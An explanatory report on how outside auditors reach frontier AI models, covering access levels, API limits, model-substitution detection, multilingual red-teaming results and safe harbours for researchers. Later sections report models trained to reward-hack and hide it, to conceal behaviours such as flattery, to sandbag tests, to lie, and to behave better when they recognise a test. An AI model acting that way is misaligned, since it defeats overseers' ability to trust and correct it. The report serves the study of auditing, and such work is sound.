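# Remote access to frontier AI models and who is able to audit them

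## What an audit of an AI model needs, and which parts distance affects

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a model as frontier if its performance is no more than twelve months behind the best. The few companies that build such models are based in a few places. OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters in San Francisco, Google and Meta have theirs a short drive to the south, and Google's AI division, Google DeepMind, is in London. The best-known Chinese developers, DeepSeek and Alibaba, are both in Hangzhou.

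A model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that the developer produces by training, so anyone who copies the weights has the model. Some developers, including DeepSeek, publish weights, which lets anyone with enough hardware download the model and examine its internal workings. The leading American companies mostly keep the weights of their strongest models on servers they control and let customers use the models over the internet.

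An audit is an outside check of a developer's model, systems or practices against a claim or a standard. The claim might be that a model will not help anyone build a biological weapon, or that the company tested for this before release. Oversight also includes the power to act on what the auditor finds. Unlike a meat inspector, who has to visit the plant, an AI auditor can do some of this work remotely. A researcher in Nairobi can question a model in an Iowa data centre from her desk.

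An auditor usually reaches a model through an application programming interface (API), which lets outside software send requests to it. She opens an account and receives a key, a secret string that identifies her. Her program sends the key, the name of a model and a prompt to the developer's server. The server checks the key, may run the prompt through a safety filter, and passes it to the model. The model works in tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. A sampling procedure picks one, the model computes again with that token added, and the process repeats until the answer is complete. To run a test of a thousand questions, her program repeats this exchange for each question. Everything after the request leaves her computer happens on machines that the developer controls.

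### Four kinds of access

What an auditor can learn depends on how much of the model they can access. The terms for different levels of access come from software testing, and *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) sets out the version that much later work has adopted.

With black-box access, the auditor sees only the model's inputs and outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal signals, such as token probabilities, which can save a lot of work. Suppose a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 tries. An auditor who sees only text needs about 30,000 tries for a 95% chance of seeing it. If the API returns token probabilities for text she supplies, she can calculate the answer's probability in one pass by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens.

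White-box access lets the auditor examine the model's weights and its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes on its way to an answer. Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor who wants to know whether a model panders to its users' politics. Without white-box access, she can only collect conversations and look for pandering, but with it she can check whether a classifier can detect the user's politics from the activations. If no classifier can, she has better evidence that the model doesn't pander than any number of conversations would give her.

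Casper and colleagues introduced the term "outside-the-box access" for access to information about a model, including its training data, internal test results and logs, and to the company's staff. Brundage and colleagues also list board minutes and records of how the company used its computing power.

Researchers apply these labels differently. Fine-tuning means training the model a little further on the auditor's own data, for instance to see whether an ability that the developer suppressed comes back. Casper and colleagues count it as white-box access, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, count its ordinary form as grey-box, and Brundage and colleagues count it as outside-the-box. The chain of thought, the working that a model writes out before it answers, is black-box for Charnock and colleagues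 and grey-box for Brundage and colleagues. Readers therefore learn little from a company's announcement of a "grey-box audit" without a list of what the evaluators could do.

How much access an auditor needs depends on what she is trying to find out. According to *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024), a page from NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, inputs and outputs may be enough to show that a system discriminates unlawfully, but estimating the harm a malicious user could do with an advanced model may require much more access.

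### Depth is one matter and location another

None of the four definitions depends on the auditor's location. Casper and colleagues describe "de facto white-box access", in which an auditor can run any analysis on the model through an API while the weights stay on the developer's servers. She can use every technique on their list that is available to an auditor who holds the weights, except copying them.

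An auditor who visits a developer's offices, on the other hand, may see very little. Charnock and colleagues list precautions that companies in other industries take with outsiders, such as document rooms and escorts. Under similar precautions, an auditor could spend a day at the developer's headquarters, read one redacted report under supervision, and leave without prompting the model.

| Access | From a distance | On the developer's premises |
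|---|---|---|
| Black-box | An ordinary API account | A terminal that returns the same kind of text |
| Grey-box | An API that also returns probabilities or other signals | The same signals, on a company machine |
| White-box | An API that runs the auditor's tools on the developer's servers | A secure room with direct access to the model |
| Outside-the-box | Encrypted file transfer, interviews by video | Document rooms, interviews in person, meetings the auditor can sit in on |

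The white-box entry in the middle column is still largely a plan. Casper and colleagues described designing an API that is comprehensive, flexible and secure as an open area of research. Two years later, Brundage and colleagues found that most evaluators had only the access of an ordinary user, and that grey-box and white-box access remained highly limited. According to Casper and colleagues, a secure room would be easier to work in than an API. But an auditor who moved to San Francisco would still need the company's permission to enter it.

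### The five parts of the capacity to audit

An auditor of an AI model needs five things: permission, deep enough access to the model, assurance that the right model is under test, resources (skill, money and computing), and the authority to compel access and to publish. A network connection helps a lot with some of these and not at all with others.

Researchers can probe public AI systems without special access, NTIA notes, though they run some risk of legal claims over terms of service or copyright. They need the developer's permission to test a model before release or to examine more than the text it produces. Remote access makes permission easier to grant, because nobody has to travel or host a visitor, and easier to withdraw, because the developer need only disable a key. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models but has no legal power to demand access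 to them, has both lost access and regained it. Permission is also usually limited in time. According to Charnock and colleagues, AISI and the evaluation group Apollo Research had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, while 20 business days is considered adequate for most evaluations under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

In principle, auditors can have deep access to the model itself from anywhere. Distance starts to matter with outside-the-box access. Files can be sent and interviews held by video, but Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to have casual conversations with employees, which are hard to arrange from another continent. This is part of the case for embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company for a long period with access close to an employee's.

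People most easily overlook the need for assurance that the auditor is testing the same system everyone else uses. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that AI systems suit black-box audits well because anyone can query them repeatedly and the results are guaranteed to match how the system behaves in practice. Without that assurance, the guarantee doesn't hold. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) sets out the problem formally. A provider advertises one model but may run another, such as a smaller one from the same family. The auditor must tell from the answers which model is running, without accusing honest providers or missing dishonest ones.

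Partial substitution is harder still to catch. If a provider quietly hands 5% of requests to a cheaper model, a test of 1,000 questions contains about 50 answers from the wrong model. If that model scores 20 points lower, the overall score drops by one point, which is easy to miss. *API-TAIL* (2026) offers a way to detect this from the returned text alone, but the auditor needs the advertised model's weights to run her own copy for comparison. She also has to allow for honest differences, since providers choose their own sampling settings and hidden instructions and rarely document them. This is feasible for an open-weight model, but she has no copy of a closed frontier model, which is where she would most want to use the method. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) similarly concludes that many techniques assume privileged access that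 hosted services do not give, and that checks on output alone often perform poorly against realistic substitution.

In that research, the dishonest provider is trying to save money, a motive that a frontier developer under audit may not have. Brundage and colleagues describe more ordinary problems, in which providers swap in compressed or weaker models when their servers are overloaded, or update a model halfway through an evaluation. Outsiders have limited means of detecting these changes. Auditors who work on site have the same difficulty, because a terminal there also returns text. Evidence about the machines, such as tamper-evident logs or hardware that certifies what it is running, would show which model is answering. Brundage and colleagues reserve those measures for their highest level of assurance, which they judged infeasible in January 2026.

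A black-box tester with remote access needs no large computers of her own, because the model runs in the developer's data centre. She can also work from almost anywhere. But she still needs the training to know what to ask and how to interpret the answers, and she still needs wages. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that an audit at their lowest level of assurance costs $300,000 to $600,000, and one at the next level costs $1 million or more.

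A remote connection does not give an auditor any authority. Whether a regulator can make a company open its systems depends on the law and on how much the company wants to do business in the regulator's territory. Developers who sign the EU's voluntary code commit to giving outside evaluators "sufficient access, information, time and resources". *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report produced with Google's support, notes that the meaning of "sufficient access" remains ambiguous. Publication raises a similar difficulty, because an evaluator who finds a fault but is not allowed to disclose it can inform only the company. Brundage and colleagues report that developers who open non-public material mostly do so under bespoke contracts, and can substantially influence when evaluators work, what they cover and what they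 publish.

### Does remote access spread oversight or concentrate it?

Structured access means letting outsiders use a model through a controlled interface without handing over the model itself. Shevlane (2022) introduced the idea in *Structured Access*, with OpenAI's GPT-3 API as an early example, and suggested that outside researchers might send the developer an analysis tool to run for them. Bucknall and Trager (2023) built on this in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* by proposing "research APIs" that would give trusted researchers deeper access than ordinary customers get.

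One hypothesis is that remote access spreads oversight, because anyone who has it can test a model. Queries cost little, and a second team elsewhere can repeat the first team's work. Bucknall and Trager reviewed the research of the time and interviewed researchers. They found that basic sampling was enough for many model evaluations, though the researchers doubted that it would remain enough. Testing through an ordinary account is also harder for a developer to prepare for than a formal audit, because the developer may not know who the tester is. Casper and colleagues warn that a developer who knows the tests can adjust the model's answers to them.

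The rival hypothesis is that remote access concentrates oversight, because whoever runs the connection decides who sees what. The developer sets the price, usage limits and depth of access, and can log each query. *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance* (Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson, 2024) warns that overly strict access policies could "centralise power and stifle critical research", a phrase that Hurel and colleagues adopt. Power could also pass from developers to a few favoured evaluators or to governments. Brundage and colleagues, several of whom work for organisations that evaluate models, prefer a mainly private system of auditors under public supervision, partly so that no single institution holds too much power.

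Shevlane anticipated the objection and gave two replies. The first was that governments or independent bodies, rather than the developer, could set the rules on access. The second was that publishing the weights would spread power less than people suppose, because it lets each user run the model freely but gives them no say over how others run it. The first reply works only if someone actually makes the rules. The second seems right about the use of models but is weaker for audits, because an auditor who has the weights can examine the model's internals without anyone's permission.

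Whether an API concentrates or spreads the ability to inspect models also depends on what it is compared with. It leaves that ability in fewer hands than if every developer published its weights, but in more hands than if outsiders could examine closed models only at the developer's headquarters.

Evidence for the spreading hypothesis would be people in countries without a frontier developer finding serious faults, without needing permission, and developers then fixing them. Deep remote access for evaluators beyond the usual few would support it more strongly. The concentration hypothesis gains support if the same few evaluators appear in developers' reports for model after model, or if companies or their home governments grant and withdraw access as they wish. The most telling evidence would be what kind of access it takes to find the worst faults. Who has privileged access matters less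 if an ordinary account can uncover most of the dangerous faults, but no number of ordinary accounts will be enough if the worst ones show up only in activations or internal records. The two hypotheses could also both be true, if almost anyone can test a model but only a few have the power to act on the results.

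## What anyone with an ordinary API account can test

In October 2026, a team led from the African Institute for Mathematical Sciences in Cameroon published *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (Anyanwu, Lemofouet et al., 2026), a safety test of six language models. The team compiled 400 harmful requests in English, more than half of them new and about Nigeria, and translated them into Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin. Some asked for election lies, others for ethnic insults or dangerous instructions. The team downloaded two models and used APIs to reach the other four, including OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. All six were well behind the frontier by then, but an auditor would test a newer model the same way.

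### From request to answer

The team's program sent each prompt separately, along with the model's name and a few settings. The most important setting is temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is. At temperature zero the model should always pick the most likely token, which makes a test easier to repeat, and the team used zero throughout. An auditor who wants to know what customers see would keep the provider's default and send each prompt many times. She can usually also cap the length of the answer and add a system prompt, a standing instruction that comes before the user's message. The team left out the system prompt to imitate an ordinary user.

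Developers of closed models don't let customers control every setting. In a March 2025 comparison of providers, *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* lists OpenAI and Anthropic as giving customers only partial control.

An API always returns text but often doesn't return token probabilities. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) tried the endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to models from more than 60 providers. (An endpoint is an address where one provider serves one model.) Of the 710 endpoints that answered, 164 (23%) returned probabilities on request. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models and all of xAI's models returned them, while the March 2025 comparison lists none for Anthropic. If a model reasons before it answers, the customer often gets only a summary of the reasoning. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution*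 describes a method that uses those summaries alone to check which model is running.

The developer can log each prompt, add hidden instructions to it, or send it to a different model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* describes a provider that compares incoming prompts with known benchmark questions, sends the matches to the genuine model, and sends the rest to a cheaper one.

Developers can also change what their APIs allow. Researchers worked out models' full output probabilities by exploiting a setting that lets users favour certain tokens, and several large providers then removed or restricted the setting. On 24 September 2025, OpenAI began rejecting requests for fewer than 16 tokens from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter. Chauvin and colleagues noticed because their monitoring method uses single-token requests.

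### Harmful requests in Yoruba, Igala and Bangla

Developers train and test their models mostly in English. *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) found that African languages make up less than 0.5% of the documents in FineWeb2, a widely used collection of non-English web text for training models. A model may therefore have learned to refuse a request in English without learning to refuse it in Yoruba.

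Here is how the four models that the Cameroon team reached by API did, as percentages of all prompts:

| Model | Refused, English | Refused, Yoruba | Harmful answer, English | Harmful answer, Yoruba | Understood, Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 47% | 1% | 18% | 41% | 72% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 69% | 55% | 13% | 6% | 92% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 38% | 0% | 16% | 31% | 31% |
| Qwen3 32B | 34% | 1% | 13% | 1% | 8% |

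Two native speakers of each language read the answers and scored harm and understanding separately. Qwen3 gave the fewest harmful answers of any model in Yoruba, but it understood only 8% of the prompts, so this doesn't show that it is safe. Its results in Pidgin are more worrying because it understood 87% of the prompts and gave harmful answers to 28%, about twice its rate in English.

GPT-4o Mini shows the largest rise in Yoruba, 23 points. The readers scored a sample of 30% of the answers, or 120 per model in each language, so the margin of error on that rise is about 11 points. Oddly, the readers' scores indicate that GPT-4o Mini understood 72% of the Yoruba prompts but only 50% of the English ones. They may have counted some of its curt refusals in English as failures to understand.

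Faruna (2026), in *LSR*, working alone, reports a similar drop in a newer model. In January 2026 Gemini 2.5 Flash refused about 90% of harmful requests in English, 55% in Yoruba and 35% in Igala, which has about two million speakers. This evidence is weaker because there were only 14 prompts per language, and the English ones were blunt while the others were framed as folklore or historical drama, so language was not the only difference. The program also recognised refusals mainly by English phrases such as "I cannot", so it could count a refusal written in Igala as compliance. The difference in framing and the method of detecting refusals probably both widen the gap.

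*Aligned in Form, Not in Meaning* (2026) tested how five commercial models handle derogatory speech in Bangla, using six kinds of test that included altered spellings and multi-turn debates. It concluded that a model's safeguards can fail even when the model understands the insult. The models were again from the cheaper "flash" and "mini" tiers, and flagship models might do better.

These tests needed no invitation from a developer, and they found faults that a test in English would miss. This supports the view that remote access spreads oversight. The support is weaker for frontier models, because auditors with limited money tend to test small, cheap ones. Anyanwu and colleagues tested only six models, citing API costs and a shortage of computing. Neither they nor Faruna reports that a developer fixed anything as a result.

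### What 30,000 clean answers prove

If an auditor sends *n* prompts and the model fails on each one independently with probability *p*, the chance that she sees no failures is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which is close to e^(−*pn*) when *p* is small. This chance falls to 5% when *pn* ≈ 3, so if she sees no failures, she can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3/*n*. To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, she needs 30,000 answers without a failure. If she sees one failure, the 3 becomes 4.7, and with 30,000 answers she can only say that the rate is below about 1 in 6,300.

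The API bill for this test is modest. If each prompt is 200 tokens long and each answer 500, the test uses 6 million tokens in and 15 million out. Chauvin and colleagues listed GPT-4.1 in 2025 at $3 per million tokens in and $12 per million out, which puts the bill at $198. Many models are much cheaper. The endpoints monitored in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) cost an average of $0.38 per million tokens in and $1.20 per million out, which would reduce the bill to about $20. A reasoning model that produces 5,000 tokens per answer would cost about $1,800 at the GPT-4.1 rates, even if the auditor never sees most of those tokens.

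Reading the answers costs far more than collecting them. At a minute each, 30,000 answers take 500 hours to read, or 1,000 if two people read every one. The auditor could use another model to grade the answers, but Anyanwu and colleagues decided against this because models are unreliable graders in languages they handle badly. A grader that catches only 80% of failures also raises the upper bound on the failure rate from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 8,000.

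Even a correct bound may not be very comforting. A model that fails once in 10,000 requests and gets a million requests a day will fail about 100 times a day. The bound also covers only prompts like the ones the auditor sent. Thirty thousand clean answers in English would not show how the model behaves in Yoruba. If the model misbehaves only when it sees a particular phrase that isn't in her prompts, she could send a million of them without finding the fault.

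Her prompts are probably not independent either. She might produce 30,000 of them by filling in 300 templates. If prompts from the same template tend to pass or fail together, she has something closer to 300 trials, which gives a bound of about 1 in 100.

Attackers read the refusal, reword the request and try again, so a persistent person may easily find a fault that almost never shows up in a random sample of prompts. Anyanwu and colleagues tested only single messages, but they cite earlier work in which models were roughly 71% more vulnerable after five turns of conversation than at the first. The model may also recognise the test and behave better during it, which is hard to rule out from text alone.

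### Which model answered?

The bound also applies only to the model that answered, which may not be the one announced or the one customers get. In 2025, server faults at Anthropic made some of Claude's answers worse for weeks before anyone detected the faults. At their peak, they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. The same year, xAI's chatbot Grok ran on X with altered system prompts on three occasions, which xAI attributed to rogue employees and a bad update.

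Asking the model what it is doesn't help much. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* found that models could usually name their family and developer but gave unreliable answers about their size. A one-line system prompt was often enough to make another company's model identify itself as Meta's Llama.

Changes to a model are easier to detect. Chauvin and colleagues sent the letter "x" to 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months and recorded the probabilities of the most likely first tokens. These probabilities vary slightly between requests because servers process requests in batches, and the other requests in a batch slightly affect the arithmetic. The team therefore compared averages over successive days and flagged only large jumps. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models and none at OpenAI's 19 endpoints. They asked four providers about some of the earlier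 suspected changes. Two didn't reply and two declined to give details, though one of those, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly.

To test the method, the team made 290 altered copies of five small open-weight models, some changed only very slightly. They scored each test by its AUC, the chance that it rates an altered model as more suspicious than an unaltered one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Their method scored 0.915, while MET, an older test that compares samples of text, scored 0.67. Hourly monitoring of one endpoint at GPT-4.1 prices would cost $0.14 a year with the new method and $146 with MET.

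Since most endpoints don't return probabilities, the group then developed a method that needs only text, described in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*. It uses prompts on which two tokens tie for first place at temperature zero. An unchanged model returns each token about half the time. Even a tiny change to the weights tends to break the tie, so that the same token comes out every time. From an unchanged model, three identical answers to one such prompt would occur by chance a quarter of the time, but getting them on each of five prompts would occur only about once in 1,000. On altered copies of open-weight models, the method reached an AUC of 0.9 for about $2.20 a year.

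The group also ran the method on 53 commercial endpoints for 23 days and found eight changes. One is confirmed by the public changelog of the provider Together AI, which had redirected requests for a Mistral model to a different, larger one. The researchers chose endpoints for their low price, so the result is weak evidence about flagship models. The method also failed on two endpoints that hide the model's reasoning, because the first token was hidden too. Many frontier models would pose the same problem.

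A change detector can't show whether the endpoint was serving the right model to begin with. To check that, the auditor needs a trusted copy of the model for comparison. *API-TAIL* makes this comparison for open-weight models. It scores how surprising each answer would be if the advertised model had written it, adjusts for the provider's apparent temperature, and counts the answers whose scores are still more than three standard deviations above what is expected. It flags the endpoint if there are more of these than honest providers' settings can explain.

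The important figure for such a test is its power, the chance that it catches a provider who is cheating. *API-TAIL* reports results for 16 combinations of substitute model, advertised model and request type. When the provider diverted 10% of 200 requests to the substitute, power was at least 69% in 13 of the combinations. One audit cost less than $0.16 in API charges, and the false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% at each of 26 honest endpoints. Power was often much lower when the provider diverted only 5% of requests. The test almost completely missed one substitute, the previous release of the same model served on its developer's own platform. Under default settings, the test had no power against this substitute when the provider diverted 10% of requests, and its power was only 7% when the provider diverted 25%.

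Older tests did worse in a comparison run by TokenRhythm Technologies, the company that developed API-TAIL. When calibrated for the same range of honest providers, neither MET nor the method from *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) caught anything at 10%. Compressed copies of a model are also difficult to spot. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, text classifiers trained to tell four models from their compressed versions were right about 50% of the time, no better than chance.

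An auditor of a closed frontier model has no such copy, but she can still send the same prompts from her own account and a colleague's and compare the responses. This might reveal whether the developer gives known auditors special treatment, as long as the developer doesn't recognise the prompts.

The problem is worst for people whom remote access was supposed to bring into auditing but who can't buy it from the developer, because it is too expensive or isn't sold in their country. Many of them use unofficial resellers, or "shadow APIs". Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, identified 17 of these services, whose addresses appear in the code of 187 research papers. They tested 24 endpoints at three of the services by sending chosen questions and comparing the answers with those of known models, and 11 failed this fingerprinting test. On a set of medical exam questions,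 Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 84% through Google's own API and about 37% through the resellers. Harmfulness scores through the resellers were sometimes lower than the official model's and sometimes nearly double. A safety audit through one of these services could therefore reach the wrong conclusion about whether a model is dangerous.

### Terms of service and safe harbours

A safety test can look just like abuse to an automatic filter. It counts 400 requests for ethnic insults and dangerous instructions as 400 violations of the terms of service, and the usual penalty is suspension. According to Stanford HAI's policy brief *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, AI companies often block safety research by imposing restrictive terms or suspending researchers who report flaws. None of the seven leading developers it covers offered comprehensive protection for outside research.

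This most deters the people with the least protection. In a talk titled *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, Shayne Longpre, one of the researchers behind the brief, said that less well-connected researchers worry about losing their accounts and perhaps their chances of a job at the companies. Almost anyone can open an ordinary account, but explicit permission to audit comes only through access programmes whose members the companies choose.

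*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) proposes that AI developers make two voluntary promises. The legal safe harbour is a promise not to sue over good-faith research, and the technical one is a promise not to close the researcher's account. In return, researchers would follow established practice for disclosing flaws and, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's summary of the paper, protect privacy and avoid harming users or disrupting the business. Most importantly, the company should not be the only judge of good faith, a power that Meta and Anthropic had reserved for themselves.

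A promise not to suspend researchers' accounts is harder to keep than a promise not to sue them. A company can wait for the facts before deciding whether to sue, but it has to decide whether to suspend a suspicious account while the requests are still coming in, and an attacker can claim to be a researcher. If the company asks researchers to register first, it is again choosing who may test.

American law doesn't settle the matter. Companies offer safe harbours to researchers who look for security flaws in ordinary software, and the Department of Justice has safeguards for them, but Stanford HAI notes that AI safety research has nothing comparable. The US Copyright Office considered an exemption but did not grant one. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* warns that some testing methods may still bring liability under the Digital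 Millennium Copyright Act's ban on breaking digital locks, or under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking.

The most concrete recent step came from HackerOne, a private security firm. SiliconANGLE's *HackerOne launches Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor* (2026) reports that on 20 January 2026 the firm launched a standard set of authorisations and legal protections for good-faith AI testers. This extends the firm's 2022 framework for ordinary security research, which many organisations have adopted, according to HackerOne's own account in SecurityBrief UK's *HackerOne launches safe harbour to protect AI testers* (2026). The new framework does not change the statutes, and it protects testers only if the company whose model they are testing has signed up.

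## What deeper access adds to an audit

In 2024, outside audits of leading models still consisted almost entirely of sending prompts and reading answers. Casper and colleagues argued that this was not enough for a rigorous audit. A black-box auditor, with only this access, misses faults that her prompts never trigger and can't test the parts of a system separately. If she asks for weapon instructions and gets none, the model may have refused or a filter may have blocked the request. If a filter blocked it, the model itself may still be dangerous. Asking the model to explain its answer helps little, because the explanation often doesn't match how the model produced the answer.

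White-box access lets an auditor compute gradients, which show how a small change in the input would change the output, and use them to find changes to a prompt that make a harmful answer more likely. She can also examine the activations for signs of what information the model contains, and she can fine-tune the model. Researchers found that fine-tuning on a handful of harmful examples could undo a model's safety measures almost entirely, which suggests that the measures hid the dangerous abilities without removing them.

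Developers had resisted this kind of access. When Google lobbied the European Union over the draft AI Act in 2021, it claimed that there would always be better ways to check a system than direct access to its source code. Casper and colleagues called the claim unsubstantiated. But they mostly argued about which techniques each kind of access makes possible, and left open how much more an auditor would find with them. Researchers have since tried to measure that, with more mixed results than the 2024 argument suggests.

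### What access, data and computing each buy

The most systematic attempt comes from Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* They simulated auditors with probes, small neural networks that take whatever an auditor can see of a model and produce a verdict. They varied three things together:

- **Access.** The least privileged probe saw only the model's output. Others also saw the scores or probabilities behind the output, and then the model's hidden layers (the stages of calculation between input and output), starting with the layer nearest the output.
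- **Data.** This was the number of queries the auditor could make.
- **Computing.** This was the size of the probe, counted in parameters.

The researchers trained and scored a probe 64 times at every combination of resources, with different random choices each time, and drew contour lines through the combinations that scored equally well. If a line slopes, the auditor can make up for less of one resource with more of another. If it runs parallel to an axis, such as the one for access, more of that resource doesn't improve the audit.

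They tried this on three tasks. For the fairness task, they trained 1,650 small classifiers, each with five inputs, one of which marked group membership. A classifier's fairness gap is the absolute difference between its average predictions for the two groups. The probes estimated this gap using between 4 and 100 queries. Except with the smallest probes, extra queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10. Enlarging the probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, but access to the hidden layers reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03.

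An auditor can measure a gap in approval rates from a model's outputs alone, if she has enough of them. Suppose she sends a lending model 50 applications from men and 50 from women, and it approves about half. The standard error of the difference between the two approval rates is √(0.25/50 + 0.25/50) = 0.10, so she couldn't tell a real gap of five percentage points from noise. With 5,000 applications from each group, the standard error falls to 0.01. She can run this test as well from an ordinary account in another country as from the developer's offices, provided she can pay for the queries and they reach the right model.

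The manipulation task drops that last assumption. The auditor sends one input, and a dishonest developer reports the model's response to a different one, chosen to flip the verdict while keeping the model's apparent confidence about the same. Goyal and colleagues scored the probes by AUROC (the AUC used above), which here is the chance that a probe gives a manipulated answer a higher suspicion score than an honest one. Probes given only the verdict scored about 0.50, no better than chance, however many queries they had and however large they were, because a yes or no alone doesn't show which input produced it.

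Seeing the raw score behind the verdict raised the AUROC by 0.08 on average. The last hidden layer added another 0.06 and the first hidden layer 0.05, while the middle layer added almost nothing. The first layer probably helps because it is closest to the input, so it still holds details that would show if the developer had substituted a different input. Beyond about 100 queries per model, more data made little difference.

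Deeper access therefore helps an auditor tell whether the answers are genuine, but it raises the average to only about 0.69. A developer willing to fake an answer might also fake the activations. Goyal and colleagues think faking many layers convincingly would be harder than flipping one verdict, though the auditor would need a sophisticated probe and many samples to detect the faked activations.

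### Detecting lies

The third task used real language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters (Mistral Small 3.1, Gemma 3, Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5). The replies came from Liars' Bench, a public collection of honest and dishonest answers. In the training examples, a user asked whether a statement was true, and the system prompt contained an instruction either to answer truthfully or to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the model had been instructed to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise got right. The probe's input included the question and the reply but not the system prompt.

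Access to the model's hidden layers mattered most in this test. A probe trained on 100 transcripts with access to one hidden layer scored 0.92, slightly better than the 0.90 it reached on 3,000 transcripts without that access. With both 3,000 transcripts and one hidden layer, it scored 0.98. The hidden layer closest to the output provided nearly all the benefit, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. For this task, an auditor may therefore need only that layer's activations, which a developer could return through an API, rather than the whole model.

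The probes did much worse on kinds of lies they hadn't been trained on. In one set, a model claims not to know the answer when a user has stated a harmful purpose. In another, it picks a different answer from the one it gives under neutral conditions, and in a third, it claims the opposite of how it usually describes itself. With full access and the most data, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 on the familiar lies to 0.67 on the new ones. Given one lie and one honest reply, a probe with that score would mistake the honest reply for the lie about a third of the time. When the models changed their answers under pressure, the probes did no better than guessing, with AUROCs of 0.49 on Llama and 0.47 on Mistral.

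More access and more training data sometimes made this worse. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the probes had partly learned to recognise traces of an instruction to lie. Those traces would be absent when a model lies without being told to.

Other researchers have found similar problems. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) notes that early detectors relied mainly on sets of factual statements, and that a later type, trained on honest and dishonest instructions, picked up spurious correlations. *Telling FIBS* (2026), however, reports highly effective probes in a setting where earlier ones had failed to detect a model's hidden goal, and it argues for more expressive probes and richer training data. The low transfer scores may therefore be due as much to using small probes trained on one kind of lie as to the limits of activations. But an auditor can't train a probe on every kind of lie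 in advance, and the most important kinds to catch may be ones nobody has thought of.

There are other reasons for caution about all three sets of results. The fairness and manipulation tasks used tiny classifiers, which are very different from frontier models. The contour charts show the best of the 64 runs on the test set, which inflates the scores for every combination. Goyal and colleagues describe their scores as a lower bound, since a better method might do more with the same resources. Most importantly, the probes only read the models. The experiments didn't fine-tune anything or use gradients to search for attacks, so they didn't test two of the main techniques in the 2024 argument.

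### Searching for what a model hides

Auditing games come closer to a real investigation. One team trains a fault into a model, and other teams try to find it without being told what it is. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran a well-known one in 2025. They trained a model to exploit flaws in how its answers were scored, known as reward hacking, and then to conceal this. Four teams searched for the hidden objective, and the three with access to the model's weights and training data found it. Goyal and colleagues note that the fourth team, which had only API access, did not.

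In this game, the successful teams could read both the model's internals and its training data, while the fourth team had only API access. The training data may have revealed the objective. With one model and one API team, the results can't separate the effects of the two kinds of access. The game is therefore stronger evidence for deeper access in general than for any particular kind, though people often cite it as evidence for white-box access.

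Later tests gave less favourable results for white-box tools. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human teams with an AI agent to repeat the game thousands of times. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a subtle preference for Russia's interests, and not to confess to it. The agent, which ran on Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each version and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. It succeeded if any guess was right.

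With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of its attempts. The best tool, which was black-box, raised this to 58.0%. It uses a second model to write many varied openings, which the target continues as plain text outside the usual chat format. White-box tools raised the success rate on the easiest models from 40.2% to 46.9% on average, but on the hardest models the agent did slightly worse with them than without.

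Deeper access may add little if the auditor uses the tools badly. Some of the models were sceptical of AI regulation when discussing particular laws. In one version of the test, the agent discovered this through ordinary chat in only 1 of 16 attempts. With a tool that breaks activations down into recognisable concepts, it succeeded in 8, because the tool's output directed it towards regulation. But it succeeded in 14 with another white-box tool, which describes activations in words, and in 15 with two black-box tools. In other cases the agent had the evidence but failed to draw the right conclusion. A more capable investigator might get more out of the same tools.

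Some of these "black-box" methods also need more access than the term implies. The winning tool needs control over how the conversation is formatted, which many commercial chat APIs don't give customers. Someone with an ordinary account may not be able to use the best black-box tools, even though those tools reveal nothing about the model's internals.

Fine-tuning has done better than reading activations in at least one study. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), researchers from AISI, the safety group FAR.AI and Anthropic had an auditing team judge which of five models were sandbagging, or hiding abilities during a test. After studying outputs and activations, the team judged only one of the five correctly. When it could also train the models, it judged two correctly.

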